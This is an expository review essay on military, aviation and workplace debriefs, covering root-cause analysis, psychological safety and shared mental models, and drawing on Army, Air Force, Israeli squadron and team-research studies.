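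Commanders then take the results to their regular training meetings. The questions for commanders in the U.S. Army's *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (2026) include whether the unit reached the proficiency they wanted and whether it needs to repeat the event. The Army now calls the review a primary tool for evaluating training, although Salter and Klein report that in 2003 the Army still stressed in its field manual that a review was not an evaluation.

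Under the Army's current instructions, the facilitator should not tell soldiers what was good or bad, should enter the discussion only when necessary, and should use a training aid only if it makes the review better. But the observer/controllers at Fort Polk already had similar advice in the 1993 circular, and many of them lectured anyway, so repeating it is unlikely to change much. FM 7-0 also requires commanders to train and certify their evaluators, including in how to run a review. That requirement is more likely to reduce lecturing, provided the training consists of practice rather than slides.

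## Tracing an error to its cause in fighter squadrons

U.S. Air Force fighter pilots learn to run a debrief when they train to lead other aircraft. According to *Fighter Feedback*, an article in the Air Force legal publication The JAG Reporter, they usually start about a year into their first assignment to an operational squadron, while training to lead a pair of fighters. They have to find a handful of genuine errors and show that they can trace one to its root cause. Experienced weapons officers, the service's expert instructors, learn to find the split-second decision that won or lost a fight. Fighter pilots get far more practice at debriefing than the Army's observer/controllers at Fort Polk did, and they have a more definite procedure for working out why something happened.

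### From the recording to the lesson

The procedure has many versions. Hawkins (2021) notes in *Bringing the Debrief into 3 Dimensions with Augmented Reality* that students at the Air Force Weapons School, which trains the weapons officers, have published papers on debriefing almost every year for two decades. D. A. Deptula wrote one of these, *Fundamentals of the Instructional Debrief*, in 2012. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) draw on it in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* for an AI tool modelled on the practice. In their summary, crew members review the mission alone and then as a group. They look for errors and usually classify the cause of each as perception, decision-making or execution.

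The Army prefers an outsider to lead a review, but in the Air Force the leader is whoever set the objectives and planned the flight. Laughlin Air Force Base's *The Art of the Debrief* adds that the leader need not be the highest-ranking person, and that a junior airman should be able to tell a colonel that he made a mistake. The leader also sets "rules of engagement," as the fighter aviator Causey (2020) calls them, to keep pride and hurt feelings out of the discussion. The drawback is that the leader may have to find fault with his own plan.

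Pilots first reconstruct the flight. Hawkins describes software that plots each aircraft's position, height and speed over time and measures the distances and angles between aircraft. Pilots still have to note some things by hand, such as the time and distance of each simulated missile shot. Many also still use a whiteboard and a model jet on a stick.

The leader then chooses what to discuss. The 131st Bomb Wing's *The Art of the Debrief, Part 2* takes its terms from an article by Robert Teschner in the Air Force's *Weapons Review*. A "desired focus point" is usually a question about where the mission fell short of its objectives. A "contributing factor" is anything that may have helped cause the problem. The "root cause" is the single contributing factor, usually the earliest, that explains the problem.

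### A missed shot

In an invented example, two fighters practise against two others that play the enemy. The leader is supposed to shoot at whichever enemy aircraft is farther north and his wingman at the one farther south, both at a range of 20 miles. Both fire on time, but one enemy aircraft is not hit and "kills" the leader.

The recordings show that the enemy aircraft swapped sides at 28 miles and that both missiles went to the same one. The wingman had locked her radar onto the southern aircraft at 32 miles, which removed the other from her display. She kept the lock after her target moved north, but on the radio she announced a shot at the southern aircraft.

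The leader writes up one focus point: "Why did nobody shoot at the second aircraft?" He leaves out an untidy turn after take-off because it had no effect on the result.

The plan assigned the missed shot to the wingman, so the debriefer goes through what she saw, chose and did. Her radio call suggests that she thought she was aiming at the southern aircraft, and when he asks, she confirms it. Given that belief, she was right to fire, and she worked the controls correctly, so her error was one of perception. The debriefer has to establish what she thought was happening before he can judge her decision.

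The same shot could have gone missing in two other ways:

- She might have seen the aircraft cross and known that the second was now hers, but stayed with the first because she thought switching would take too long. That would be a decision error. She and the leader could work out how long a switch takes and agree on the shortest range at which it is still worth trying.
- She might have decided to switch but pressed the wrong control and locked on to the first aircraft again. For this execution error, she should practise the sequence in a simulator.

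Neither remedy would help with what actually happened. With more simulator practice, she would only lock on to the wrong aircraft faster.

The leader still needs to know why she missed the crossing. He lists the possible factors: the two enemy aircraft crossed, she locked on early, he saw the crossing and did not mention it, and his briefing before the flight had not said when to lock on. He strikes out the first because enemies will keep crossing. The earliest of the rest is the gap in the briefing, which was his mistake. On the next flight, both pilots will keep the two enemy aircraft on their displays until 25 miles, and whoever sees them cross will say so. This gives the pilots something specific to do differently, which a lesson such as "communicate better" would not, and they can check the next recording to see whether they did it.

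The rule about the earliest factor takes some judgement, because someone could go on to ask why the briefing had a gap, and then why nobody had checked it. A sensible place to stop is the earliest factor that the people in the room can change. Naming a single root cause also risks overlooking the others. Here the leader could have prevented the miss by speaking up, despite the gap in the briefing.

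"Perception" is also a broad category. Researchers who study situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, distinguish between noticing something, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A wingman who sees two symbols cross but doesn't realise that her target has changed needs different help from one who never saw them cross.

Close questioning about decisions has some experimental support. *Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training* reports a trial in which instructors learned a protocol based on the critical decision method, a structured way of interviewing people about a choice they made. Pilots whose debriefs followed the protocol had better situation awareness and overall performance in training missions than a control group. This suggests that how an instructor asks about a decision affects what pilots learn from the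 flight, though the trial did not test the three classes of error.

### An Israeli F-16 squadron

*How Organizations Learn* (Ron, Lipshitz and Popper, 2006) examines how participants experience such reviews. Ron observed reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron and interviewed 13 pilots and navigators, about 30 percent of its aircrew, for one to two hours each. The researchers consulted the squadron commander to choose volunteers who included both novices and veterans, and they interviewed the commander and his two deputies as part of this group. They coded the transcripts line by line. To check their main conclusions, they gave an 81-item questionnaire to 24 instructors at the air force's flight school, each of whom completed about half of the items.

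The squadron spent 40 to 50 percent of its training and operational flying days on reviews, though less in wartime. A flight lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the crews who had flown together then reviewed it for 45 minutes, going through each pilot's cockpit video. They did this two or three times on a typical day. At the end of the day, all the aircrews met for an hour to watch films that the pilots themselves had chosen because they showed an error that was common, dangerous or against the rules. The person who led a formation also led its review, and could be junior to the others in rank and experience.

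One interviewee guessed that without the video they would miss about 40 percent of what had happened. Flight instructors discouraged storytelling from the start. If a cadet began telling a story, they would interrupt and ask him why he had failed.

### What else the reviews did

Besides correcting errors, the reviews had functions that Ron and colleagues call social control. The commander used the daily meeting to see how each pilot was doing, decide whom to assign to which mission, reprimand people who broke safety rules, and communicate his intent. Pilots learned to "fly the post-flight review", meaning to fly in a way that would look good on the screen later. Fear of embarrassment may make people fly more carefully, but it could also discourage them from trying anything unusual. One interviewee thought that reviewing only results would push pilots to win regardless of procedure, and that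 this was less likely when the reviews covered how they flew.

Debriefing also served psychological functions. One pilot compared the daily review to a tribe gathering around a camp fire. Another admitted that some pilots enjoyed watching others fail. The habit also spread beyond flying. A pilot who had learned to surf as a child simply by falling off later took up skiing and found himself debriefing each fall.

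These functions can conflict. The commander said that if he fined people for every error, they would stop disclosing them, but if he never disciplined anyone, they would think anything was allowed. The Army has the same tension between learning and evaluation, but here the punishment could come during the review itself, in front of 40 or 50 colleagues.

### Why the pilots were open

Ron and colleagues attribute the pilots' frankness mainly to five shared values. Pilots keep investigating until they understand an error (inquiry), would rather lose face than miss a chance to learn (integrity), and let others see what they did and thought (transparency). They judge a comment by its relevance, not the speaker's rank (issue orientation), and take responsibility for applying the lessons (accountability). The pilots also believe that everyone makes errors.

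Ron and colleagues give psychological safety a smaller part in their explanation. The interviewees found the small, relaxed formation reviews more useful for learning than the daily meeting, which suggests that safety helped. But criticism could be relentless, and the researchers prefer to attribute the pilots' ability to learn under it to resilience, a self-critical attitude and years of training in the same habits. The air force also picks its candidates from the whole pool of Israeli recruits and then drops many of them.

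Video probably does more than the squadrons' values to keep pilots honest in reviews. Pilots have little reason to lie about a manoeuvre that everyone is about to watch, which may be why one interviewee said he had never met a pilot who lied in a review. Values may matter more when a pilot describes what he was thinking, because recordings are less of a check on that.

The evidence for the five values is also weaker than it looks. The values come from a model that Lipshitz and Popper had published with a colleague in 2002, and the team used that model for some of its initial codes, so finding the values in the interviews does not independently confirm the model. The flight instructors mostly agreed with the conclusions, apart from some about psychological needs, but they came from the same culture. Their answers are good evidence that the air force's pilots recognise this picture of their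 reviews, but they do not show which of the values, if any, made the pilots honest.

### Organisational learning mechanisms

A pilot can learn to stop repeating an error without his air force learning anything. Ron and colleagues use the term organisational learning mechanism for an established arrangement in which members of an organisation collect, analyse, record and share information relevant to its performance. Individuals do the learning, and it becomes organisational when it changes something that remains after they leave, such as a written procedure or a training course.

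They contrast this with an episode that the researcher Edwin Hutchins observed on a ship that had lost propulsion and electrical power. Two members of the navigation team worked out a new way to share their calculations and helped bring the ship safely into port. Nobody wrote the method down, so the navy lost it when both men left the service. In the Israeli air force, the squadron would have debriefed such an episode first, and then a special unit at headquarters would have debriefed it under a procedure for near accidents. The unit would have sent a video and the lessons to every relevant squadron and, if necessary, changed doctrine. On a smaller scale, the squadron's deputy commander copied useful comments from the daily review directly into the squadron's standing procedures.

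Holding a review does not guarantee that anyone will use its lessons. One interviewee said that after a review ended, some pilots took up its lessons and others ignored them. *Discerning the quality of organizational learning* compares two successful and two unsuccessful sets of reviews after accidents in an elite Israeli combat unit. The successful sets produced lessons that became part of how the unit operated, and this depended on winning over its members.

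### How far the method transfers

Ron and colleagues are cautious about generalising from one squadron with an unusual population, tasks that resemble rehearsals and a narrow technical focus. Their caution makes sense if we imagine a company reviewing a contract bid that it lost after six months' work. The company could not spend nearly as long on the review as it spent on the bid. It would have emails, but nothing like a cockpit video to show what each person was looking at when they set the price. The customer may never give the real reason for choosing someone else, so the company cannot be sure that it made an error. Its next bid may be a year away and to a different customer, which makes it hard to tell whether a lesson worked.

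Air forces also face some of these problems. Hawkins writes that reconstructing what happened becomes extremely difficult in large exercises, and that some of them need extra staff to do it.

Fighter pilots also have time and expert help that others lack. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 articles on methods that hospitals might borrow from aviation, the military and similar fields. The reviewers considered debriefing promising, but the quantitative studies differed too much to combine. They also cite reports that healthcare workers have too little time to learn as a team after serious incidents and fear punishment for reporting them. Groups that debrief without an instructor also have to rely partly on their own assessments, which agree only moderately with objective measures, according to *What's My Status?*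 (Choy, Anania and colleagues, 2022).

The three classes of error are easier to adopt than the rest of the system because they need no special equipment. *How debriefs build better pilots*, from AOPA, the American association for private aircraft owners and pilots, recommends them to civilian flight instructors and suggests concentrating on two or three events when time is short. The main complication outside the cockpit is that perceiving, deciding and acting are often different people's jobs. In the lost bid, an analyst may have estimated the costs, a director set the price and a salesman presented the offer. If the price was too high, the director may have misjudged the market, or he may have chosen sensibly from a bad estimate. To find out, the company would have to ask him what he thought the costs were when he set the price.

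## Why people speak honestly in a debrief, or do not

Only the wingman can say which aircraft she thought she was shooting at, even if a cockpit recording can show that both missiles went to the same one. Similarly, the director who set the price on the lost bid knows best what he thought the costs were. If he misjudged them, he also has the most to lose by saying so, perhaps to the people who will decide on his next promotion.

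Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, describes the risks of speaking up. People who admit an error or ask for help may look incompetent, and they may also lose pay, promotions or assignments if their listeners have a say in those. The whole team benefits from their honesty, but only they take the risk, so they can have good reason to keep quiet even when that hurts everyone else.

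People in the same organisation can judge this risk very differently. In an earlier study of drug errors in hospitals, one nurse told Edmondson that the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" If the hospital had compared these teams by reported errors, it could easily have concluded that the frightened team was more careful.

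People may also stay silent when they are not afraid. Edmondson cites 1987 work by Stasser and Titus, who found that groups mostly discuss what their members already know in common and leave out what only one of them knows. A tank driver may not mention a blocked track because the conversation never reaches it. A facilitator can fix that by asking him, but asking won't help much if he expects to suffer for the answer.

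### The study of work teams

Edmondson defines psychological safety as a belief, shared by a group's members, that no one will be embarrassed, rejected or punished for speaking up. This differs from being close-knit, since members of a close group may avoid disagreeing with one another. It also differs slightly from trust, which means giving colleagues the benefit of the doubt rather than expecting to receive it from them.

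She tested the idea at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. After observing and interviewing some of its teams, she sent questionnaires to all members of 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 of them replied. They rated seven statements about psychological safety, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Seven other statements covered learning behaviour, such as whether the team regularly looked for better ways to work and whether people spoke up to test assumptions. In addition, 135 managers who received the teams' work rated how well each team learned and performed.

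Members of the same team tended to give similar answers about safety, which supports treating it as a property of the team. Teams that felt safer also reported much more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation fell to 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning. Teams that reported more learning also got better performance ratings from those managers, with a correlation of 0.52. Once Edmondson took learning into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance, as one would expect if safety helps mainly by getting people to discuss problems.

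The figure of 0.80 probably overstates the relationship, because the same people answered both sets of questions and some of the questions are close in meaning. One statement about safety says that members can bring up problems and tough issues, which is similar to speaking up to test assumptions. A statistical check did separate the two sets, and the managers' ratings give some protection against this problem. But the managers' answers about learning and performance overlapped so much that Edmondson avoided comparing them with each other.

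Edmondson says that a survey taken at one time cannot show what caused what. Psychological safety may encourage people to discuss errors, but it may also grow because people discussed an error and nobody punished them. She thinks the two probably reinforce each other. A capable manager could also produce both the safety and the discussion.

Her interviews give a better idea of how safety might work. Members of the Stain Team, a production team with a high score for learning, recalled that when workers further down the line complained of drips on a part, they used to watch for a mistake by whoever had complained. Now they thanked him and fixed the drips, because they believed he wanted a better product. When they had doubts about a part, they asked outsiders to look it over but didn't tell them what the worry was, much as a good facilitator avoids suggesting the answer. In the Publications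 Team, which had a low score, a long-time member complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

Edmondson picked these two teams because of their survey scores, so their stories illustrate her result without testing it again.

### Later evidence on learning and performance

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. At the team level, psychological safety correlated at 0.52 with learning behaviour and 0.50 with sharing information, after they corrected for imprecise measurement. The correlation with task performance was a modest 0.29, which makes sense because a team can discuss its mistakes freely and still lack the skill or equipment to do better.

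The results for individuals give more reason for caution. Their psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with subjective ratings of performance, but only 0.07 with objective measures. The correlation was also higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19). A supervisor who likes an employee may make him feel safe and also rate him generously, which would produce a correlation even if he worked no better than anyone else. Frazier and colleagues found no significant gap of either kind for team performance.

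Most of this research is correlational, and the link with learning is considerably firmer than the link with performance. It also relies largely on what people say about their teams. *Laborious but Elaborate* (Kolbe and Boos, 2019) argues that researchers should rely less on questionnaires and instead record and code how team members behave from moment to moment. In debriefs, a researcher could count how often junior members disclose something new, and note whether they stop after a senior colleague criticises one of them. This would be slow, but it would measure candour more directly than asking people afterwards whether they felt comfortable.

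### What people think the meeting is for

Suppose an observer writes that a platoon leader halted for ten minutes without a good reason. If the note is only for that afternoon's review, the observer can be blunt, and the platoon leader can admit that he misread the map. If the note will also go into the file for the platoon leader's next promotion, the observer may soften it and the platoon leader may blame the radio, leaving the company with less reliable accounts of the halt from both of them.

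In research on performance appraisal, ratings became less accurate and people more guarded once decisions depended on the result. This supports both parts of the explanation, but indirectly, because in an appraisal one person judges another, while a debrief is a joint inquiry.

The organiser can announce that the meeting is for learning, but participants will also remember what happened to the last person who admitted a mistake. Edmondson expects team members to form their beliefs about how others will react from such experiences, so one reprimand could outweigh many announcements. If colleagues responded to a mistake with interest, people conclude that mistakes do not lead to rejection.

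### Leaders who admit their own errors

A leader who begins with his own mistake shows the others that admitting one is allowed. The leader in the fighter example could open by saying that his briefing did not cover when to lock on, and the wingman would find it easier to say that she never saw the aircraft cross. Edmondson gives a similar reason to expect this to work: team members pay particular attention to how their leader behaves.

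She did not test it, however. Her questions about leaders covered whether they called meetings to discuss progress, were available for consultation and were a steady presence. Teams with such leaders felt safer, but this link fell just short of statistical significance once she accounted for the support the team got from the company, such as information and training. That support had a clearer link with how safe teams felt.

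Frazier and colleagues found that teams with good relations with their leaders felt safer, but the correlation was 0.44 when the same people rated both things and only 0.15 when the ratings came from different sources. Some people probably rate everything about their workplace favorably, which would inflate the first figure and is another reason to be careful about how much influence to credit to leaders.

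The closest evidence about reviews themselves comes from a survey of 89 firefighters by Allen, Reiter-Palmon and Prange. Where leaders were considerate and focused on learning, firefighters thought better of the reviews and of how seriously their team and department took safety. This fits the advice that leaders should be the first to admit a mistake, but being considerate covers much more than that, so the advice rests mainly on a plausible argument.

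### Suspending rank

Kolbe and Boos describe a typical bad debrief after a patient's heart stops unexpectedly during surgery. The attending physicians argue about who caused it while the residents and nurses say little. After a few minutes, the most senior physician explains why everybody did what they did, then ends the meeting by telling the team the mistake must not happen again. The team has not heard what the nurses saw, and the senior physician may leave believing the nurses agree.

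Another of their examples shows how such silence can be recorded as agreement. A group of cancer specialists is leaning towards putting a patient into a clinical trial when the chief of surgery arrives late and says the patient must have an operation. None of the others repeats the arguments for the trial, and the minutes record a unanimous vote for surgery. Anyone who later took those minutes as proof of shared understanding would be misled.

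The usual way to keep rank from inhibiting people is to announce that it does not count during the meeting. This is easy to do, but a resident knows that rank will count again in an hour. Changing the order of speaking is more concrete, and Salter and Klein saw better participation at Fort Polk when the lowest-ranking soldiers spoke first. S. L. A. Marshall went further and kept officers out of his interviews in Korea, which may have made the men franker but also meant that their officers did not hear them. The Israeli fighter squadron let juniors lead reviews. None of these examples shows how much suspending rank by itself adds to candour.

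### Keeping reviews apart from promotion and discipline

An organisation can keep notes from a review out of personnel files, remove names before passing on the lessons, and have someone other than the participants' boss lead the discussion. Keeping notes out of personnel files has the best support of the three, although the evidence comes from research on appraisal meetings rather than debriefs.

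A debrief is difficult to separate completely from performance evaluation when the boss attends. If a platoon leader admits to misreading a map, the boss cannot forget it and would be foolish to send him alone on a task that depends on map-reading. The boss cannot keep a promise that nothing in the review will have consequences, but he can keep a promise not to punish the admission and to offer training before he considers replacing anyone.

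Another safeguard is to keep discussion of how people worked separate from discussion of the outcome. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) repeats twelve practices that Salas and others had recommended for medical teams. One is to make members feel comfortable, and another is to give feedback on results later and less often than feedback on process. A nurse may find it easier to explain why she prepared a certain dose if the discussion doesn't begin with the harm to the patient.

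### Firefighters' reviews and safety climate

Reviews may also change what people believe about safety at work. Allen, Baran and Scott (2010) studied 67 firefighting crews in *After-action reviews: A venue for the promotion of safety climate*. Safety climate is the shared understanding of how much an organisation supports and rewards working safely. It concerns hazards such as smoke and collapsing roofs, whereas psychological safety concerns the risk of speaking up.

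Crews that held reviews more often had a better safety climate, both within the crew and in their view of the wider organisation. They also tended to have stronger safety norms, which statistically accounted for the better climate within the crew. At very busy stations, frequent reviews were not linked to how crews saw the organisation. Perhaps crews there rush their reviews, or perhaps they learn more about the organisation's priorities from their workload than from any discussion.

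Allen, Baran and Scott write that frequent reviews improved safety climate, but their analysis does not rule out other explanations. Allen and colleagues note in a later article that whether a fire crew holds a review generally depends on its leader. A captain who cares about safety may hold more reviews and also insist on proper equipment, and that insistence may convince the crew that safety matters, even if the reviews do not. Researchers could test the effect of the reviews themselves by asking a random half of the captains to hold one after every call.

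In another paper called *After-Action Reviews*, Crowe, Allen and colleagues (2017) asked firefighters what people do in good and bad reviews and found strong agreement. In a second study, they linked good behaviour by attendees to team building and possibly to a better safety climate. They relied on 311 responses to online surveys, so crews that already got on well may have remembered their reviews more kindly.

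Allen and colleagues warn that a poor review may reinforce an inaccurate story, spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels responsible, and lead to groupthink, in which members stop questioning the group's view. The surgical team whose senior physician explained everything for them would be at risk of this.

### Does protection from blame weaken accountability?

If people can escape the consequences of an error by confessing it in a review, careless people have less reason to take care. The Israeli squadron's commander said that pilots would think anything was allowed if he never disciplined them. Colleagues may also resent the leniency, especially if someone got hurt.

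Edmondson says that psychological safety does not mean permissiveness, and many safety specialists make a similar distinction under the name "just culture". They would protect people who make honest errors but still punish recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious danger without good reason. Punishing the soldier who fired the accidental shot at Fort Polk would not have fixed his lack of training. But if he had known the weapon well and left the safety off as a joke, discipline would have been reasonable.

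But someone has to find out which of these happened, and the soldier's own account may be the best evidence. If he knows that his answer will decide whether he is trained or punished, he has a reason to say that he never learned how the safety worked. So the distinction brings back some of the fear that the review was supposed to remove.

An organisation can reduce this problem by using other evidence to establish recklessness, such as training records, earlier warnings and recordings. It can also tell people beforehand which acts it will not protect, and have the facilitator stop the review and refer the matter to a separate inquiry if such an act comes up. Some people with serious things to admit will still keep quiet, but this is probably acceptable, because they would have even more reason to keep quiet in a meeting that also punished ordinary mistakes.

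Blame does not reliably make people take responsibility. Joe, a member of the Stain Team, told Edmondson that when a faulty part came back in the old days, people would say "I don't remember". By the time she interviewed him, he thought any of them would say, "Yeah, I did that."

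## How debriefs align team members' mental models

Team members can speak frankly in a debrief and still leave with different ideas of what they agreed. Researchers can't see this in the team's score, so they have to measure members' understanding directly to find out whether debriefs make it more alike.

### Models of the task, the team and the strategy

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to explain what is happening and predict what will happen next. Psychologists first used the term for people operating machines. Around 1990, Cannon-Bowers and Salas applied it to teams after noticing that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. The usual explanation is that people with similar models can anticipate one another when there is little time to communicate (Lim and Klein, 2006). For example, a platoon crossing open ground cannot stop to ask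 whether anyone is covering it.

Researchers mostly distinguish two kinds of mental model. A task model covers the job, including its main duties, equipment and resources. A team model covers how the members depend on one another and who is supposed to do what. In the tank company, the task model includes how far a gun can shoot, and the team model includes the fact that the other platoon will not move until it hears a report. It also helps to treat strategy separately. Strategy covers what the group is trying to achieve and what it will do if the plan fails. Two officers can agree on the range of the guns and on everyone's duties, yet disagree about whether to press on after losing a platoon. Most of the misunderstandings in the battalion experiment concerned strategy.

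Team members can know different things as long as they know who knows what, an arrangement psychologists call transactive memory. A gunner, for example, can do his job without knowing how to repair the radio if he knows who can. A debrief could improve transactive memory without making members' mental models more alike, for instance if a platoon leader learns that one of his drivers knows the ground well.

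### Agreeing and being right

The similarity of teammates' mental models is how closely they match one another, and their accuracy is how closely they match a correct model, in practice usually an expert's. If all the models are accurate, they must also be similar, but very similar models can still be wrong.

Researchers usually measure both by asking each person separately to rate how closely each pair of concepts in a list is related. Suppose a researcher gives the two platoon leaders four concepts: the covering position, protection for the crossing platoon, a clear view of the enemy, and the next phase of the attack. Each man rates the six possible pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). All the numbers here are invented.

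| Pair | Crossing leader | Covering leader before | Covering leader after | Expert | Crossing leader if misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and protection | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Position and view | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Position and next phase | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Protection and view | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Protection and next phase | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| View and next phase | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

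The researcher then correlates the two men's columns. The correlation is near 1 if they rate the same pairs highly, near 0 if there is no pattern, and negative if one tends to give high ratings where the other gives low ones. Before the debrief, it is −0.53. The covering leader thinks of the position mainly as a place to wait for the next phase and hardly connects it with protecting anyone. In the debrief, he learns the position's purpose. The crossing leader's ratings stay the same, and the correlation between the two men's ratings rises to 0.91. The covering leader's correlation with the expert also rises, from −0.33 to 0.95.

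Now suppose the debrief goes badly. The covering leader argues his case well and persuades the crossing leader that the position was a waiting place all along. The crossing leader's new ratings are in the last column. The two leaders' ratings now correlate at 0.95, so anyone who measured only similarity would judge this debrief slightly better than the good one. But it taught the wrong lesson, since their ratings correlate with the expert's at −0.33 and −0.29.

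Real studies use more concepts, which means many more ratings, since 20 concepts make 190 pairs. Researchers often feed the ratings into Pathfinder, a program that turns each person's answers into a network of concepts and calculates how much two networks overlap. Researchers can also have people sort cards into groups.

All these methods can find disagreement only about the concepts on the list. If the platoon leaders' misunderstanding was about a radio code word that the researcher left out, their ratings could still match almost perfectly. Measuring accuracy also requires an expert who is right. It is reasonable to expect one for a drill the Army has practised for decades, but one is harder to find for a new kind of operation, on which experts may disagree.

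### Whether similar models go with better performance

In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions together in a computer flight-combat simulation. Each student worked alone to complete two sets of ratings, one for their mental model of the task and one for their model of the team. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together and performed better. Similarity no longer predicted performance after controlling for the quality of teamwork, as we would expect if similar models help by making coordination easier. The students' general ability could also have contributed to these results, because two quick learners may both pick up the right model and fly well.

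In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies covering 3,738 groups and corrected the correlations for imprecise measurement. Similarity of mental models correlated with team performance at 0.30 and accuracy at 0.34, a difference too small to show that accuracy matters more. The correlations were lower, at 0.25 for similarity and 0.30 for accuracy, where researchers measured performance objectively, for example by the number of targets destroyed.

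Teams with shared mental models tend to perform better, but the relationship is modest. Transactive memory had a stronger relationship with performance, at 0.44, which suggests that a debrief aimed only at getting everyone to think alike may neglect something more useful. But much of that research relied on members' reports about their own teams, so the measures may explain some of the difference.

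DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared models correlated most strongly with performance in project teams (0.52), followed by decision-making teams (0.40) and action teams (0.25). They had also expected shared models to matter most in action teams, such as combat crews, whose members must coordinate their movements quickly. The result is hard to square with the usual explanation that shared models save people from having to talk, since project teams generally have plenty of time to talk. Action teams in these studies may have practised their tasks so thoroughly that they coordinated largely through drills. If so, shared models might matter more when a situation doesn't fit the drill.

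The link between similarity and performance was about the same across studies that compared the structure of members' knowledge, as the paired ratings do, but it ranged from roughly nothing to strong across studies that used ordinary rating scales. These scales include statements such as "We understand each other", and the battalion commanders who approved answers that did not match their intent might well have agreed with that.

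The review found that team cognition predicted performance even after allowing for how well teams worked together and how united they felt. Those two factors explained 11.6 percent of the differences in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4 percent. Mathieu and colleagues had found no such additional effect in their student pairs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the review's measure of cognition included transactive memory as well as shared models.

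### Guided team self-correction

None of this shows that a debrief can change team members' mental models. The best-known method for changing them is guided team self-correction, in which a team uses an expert model of good teamwork to diagnose its own. The U.S. Navy's version is Team Dimensional Training.

The expert model comes first, because it supplies the headings for everything else. The Navy's has four:

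- Information exchange, such as passing on what you see before anyone asks for it.
- Communication delivery, such as making reports complete, brief and clear.
- Supporting behaviour, such as correcting a colleague's error or taking over part of his work.
- Initiative and leadership, such as stating priorities and giving guidance.

Before the exercise, the facilitator explains the headings in a briefing and the team sets goals. During the exercise, observers write down examples of good and bad teamwork under each heading. Afterwards, the team briefly reviews the events and the result, then discusses each heading in turn. The facilitator asks members for their own examples, including things that went well, and turns to the observers' notes when the members miss something important. For each example, the team works out its consequences and what to do in future. The goals it settles on go into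 the briefing for the next exercise.

Under the heading of information exchange, the tank company's facilitator might ask when somebody passed on something that another platoon needed. A driver in the covering platoon might say that he knew they were running late but assumed the commander knew too. The facilitator could then ask whether anything similar happened elsewhere, and someone might recall that an hour earlier nobody had reported a minefield on the other flank. A chronological review would probably treat these as separate mistakes, one about a late arrival and the other about a minefield. Under information exchange, they are both examples of people keeping quiet because they thought somebody else had already spoken.

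This is the main argument for the method. UC San Diego's *Guided Team Self-Correction* says a team might benefit from it if its debriefs follow the order of events or dwell on the result of one scenario, because such debriefs can produce strategies that fit only that scenario. The headings also give members a common set of categories, which is close to what the paired ratings measure. The drawback is that a chain of delays, each causing the next, is easier to follow in order. Much of what the tank company needs to learn is about timing, so it would still have to spend some of the meeting going through events in sequence.

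The method can also work outside exercises. In one primary-care trial, *Improving team coordination in primary-care settings via multifaceted team-based feedback*, clinical teams held 15- to 20-minute debriefs based on a report about their own coordination. Each team finished by writing down two things to start doing, two to stop and two to continue.

### The Navy studies of 2008

In *Guided team self-correction*, Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2008) tested the method on Navy command and control teams, whose members piece together reports and decide how to respond. They compared it with the usual debrief for such teams, which went through events in order and involved members less. In their first study, of 25 teams, those that used guided team self-correction developed more accurate mental models of teamwork. In the second, of 13 teams, those that used it showed better teamwork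 and achieved better outcomes.

This comparison is stronger evidence than one with teams that had no debrief, because both groups discussed their performance. It indicates that the way a team conducts its debrief can affect both what members understand and how they perform. But guided team self-correction differs from the usual debrief in two ways, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The discussion is organized under headings rather than chronologically, and members take a greater part in it. A chronological debrief might have worked as well if members had done most of the talking.

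The finding about accuracy also needs care. If accuracy was judged against the same expert model of teamwork that organised the debriefs, the teams that used it had in effect rehearsed the answers. In a 2001 paper by Smith-Jentsch and others, quoted by York University, a single hour of computer-based training made people's card sorts of teamwork concepts more consistent. People can evidently learn to arrange these concepts in the approved way without discussing any event together. That may be worth doing, but it doesn't show that they understand why a colleague halted.

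The first study showed an effect on mental models, and the second showed an effect on teamwork and outcomes. Because the two studies involved different groups of teams, they don't establish that better models produced the better outcomes.

A later field test with soldiers, *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), doesn't close the gap. It adapted the Navy method for Army infantry squads that had to treat casualties under fire. Four squads had three and a half days of training, including reviews under the Navy headings, and four had one day of live exercises with standard AARs. In the two live scenarios that both groups completed, the first group carried out 55 and then 78 percent of the casualty-care actions on the observers' checklists, while the second group carried out 40 and then 38 percent. Members of the first group also rated their squads higher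 on noticing and understanding what was going on, at 3.46 versus 3.23 on a four-point scale.

The longer training included classroom lessons, stress management and practice in a simulator, so the reviews may have contributed little to the difference. Johnston and colleagues could not assign squads at random, and one of the four trained squads missed the last scenario. They also did not compare what individual soldiers understood, and the members of a squad may all say that it grasped the situation while having different ideas of what the situation was.

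### What carries the effect

The main quantitative review of debriefs, published in 2013, found a substantial average gain in performance but included no other outcome. It therefore does not show whether better-aligned mental models explain the gain. A team might also improve because its members agreed on a rule, set a harder goal, learned who knows what, or each corrected a mistake of their own.

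*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed controlled trials of 72 programmes, which included team reviews along with lectures, workshops and simulations. Training improved both teamwork and performance, but this doesn't show that team members' understanding changed too.
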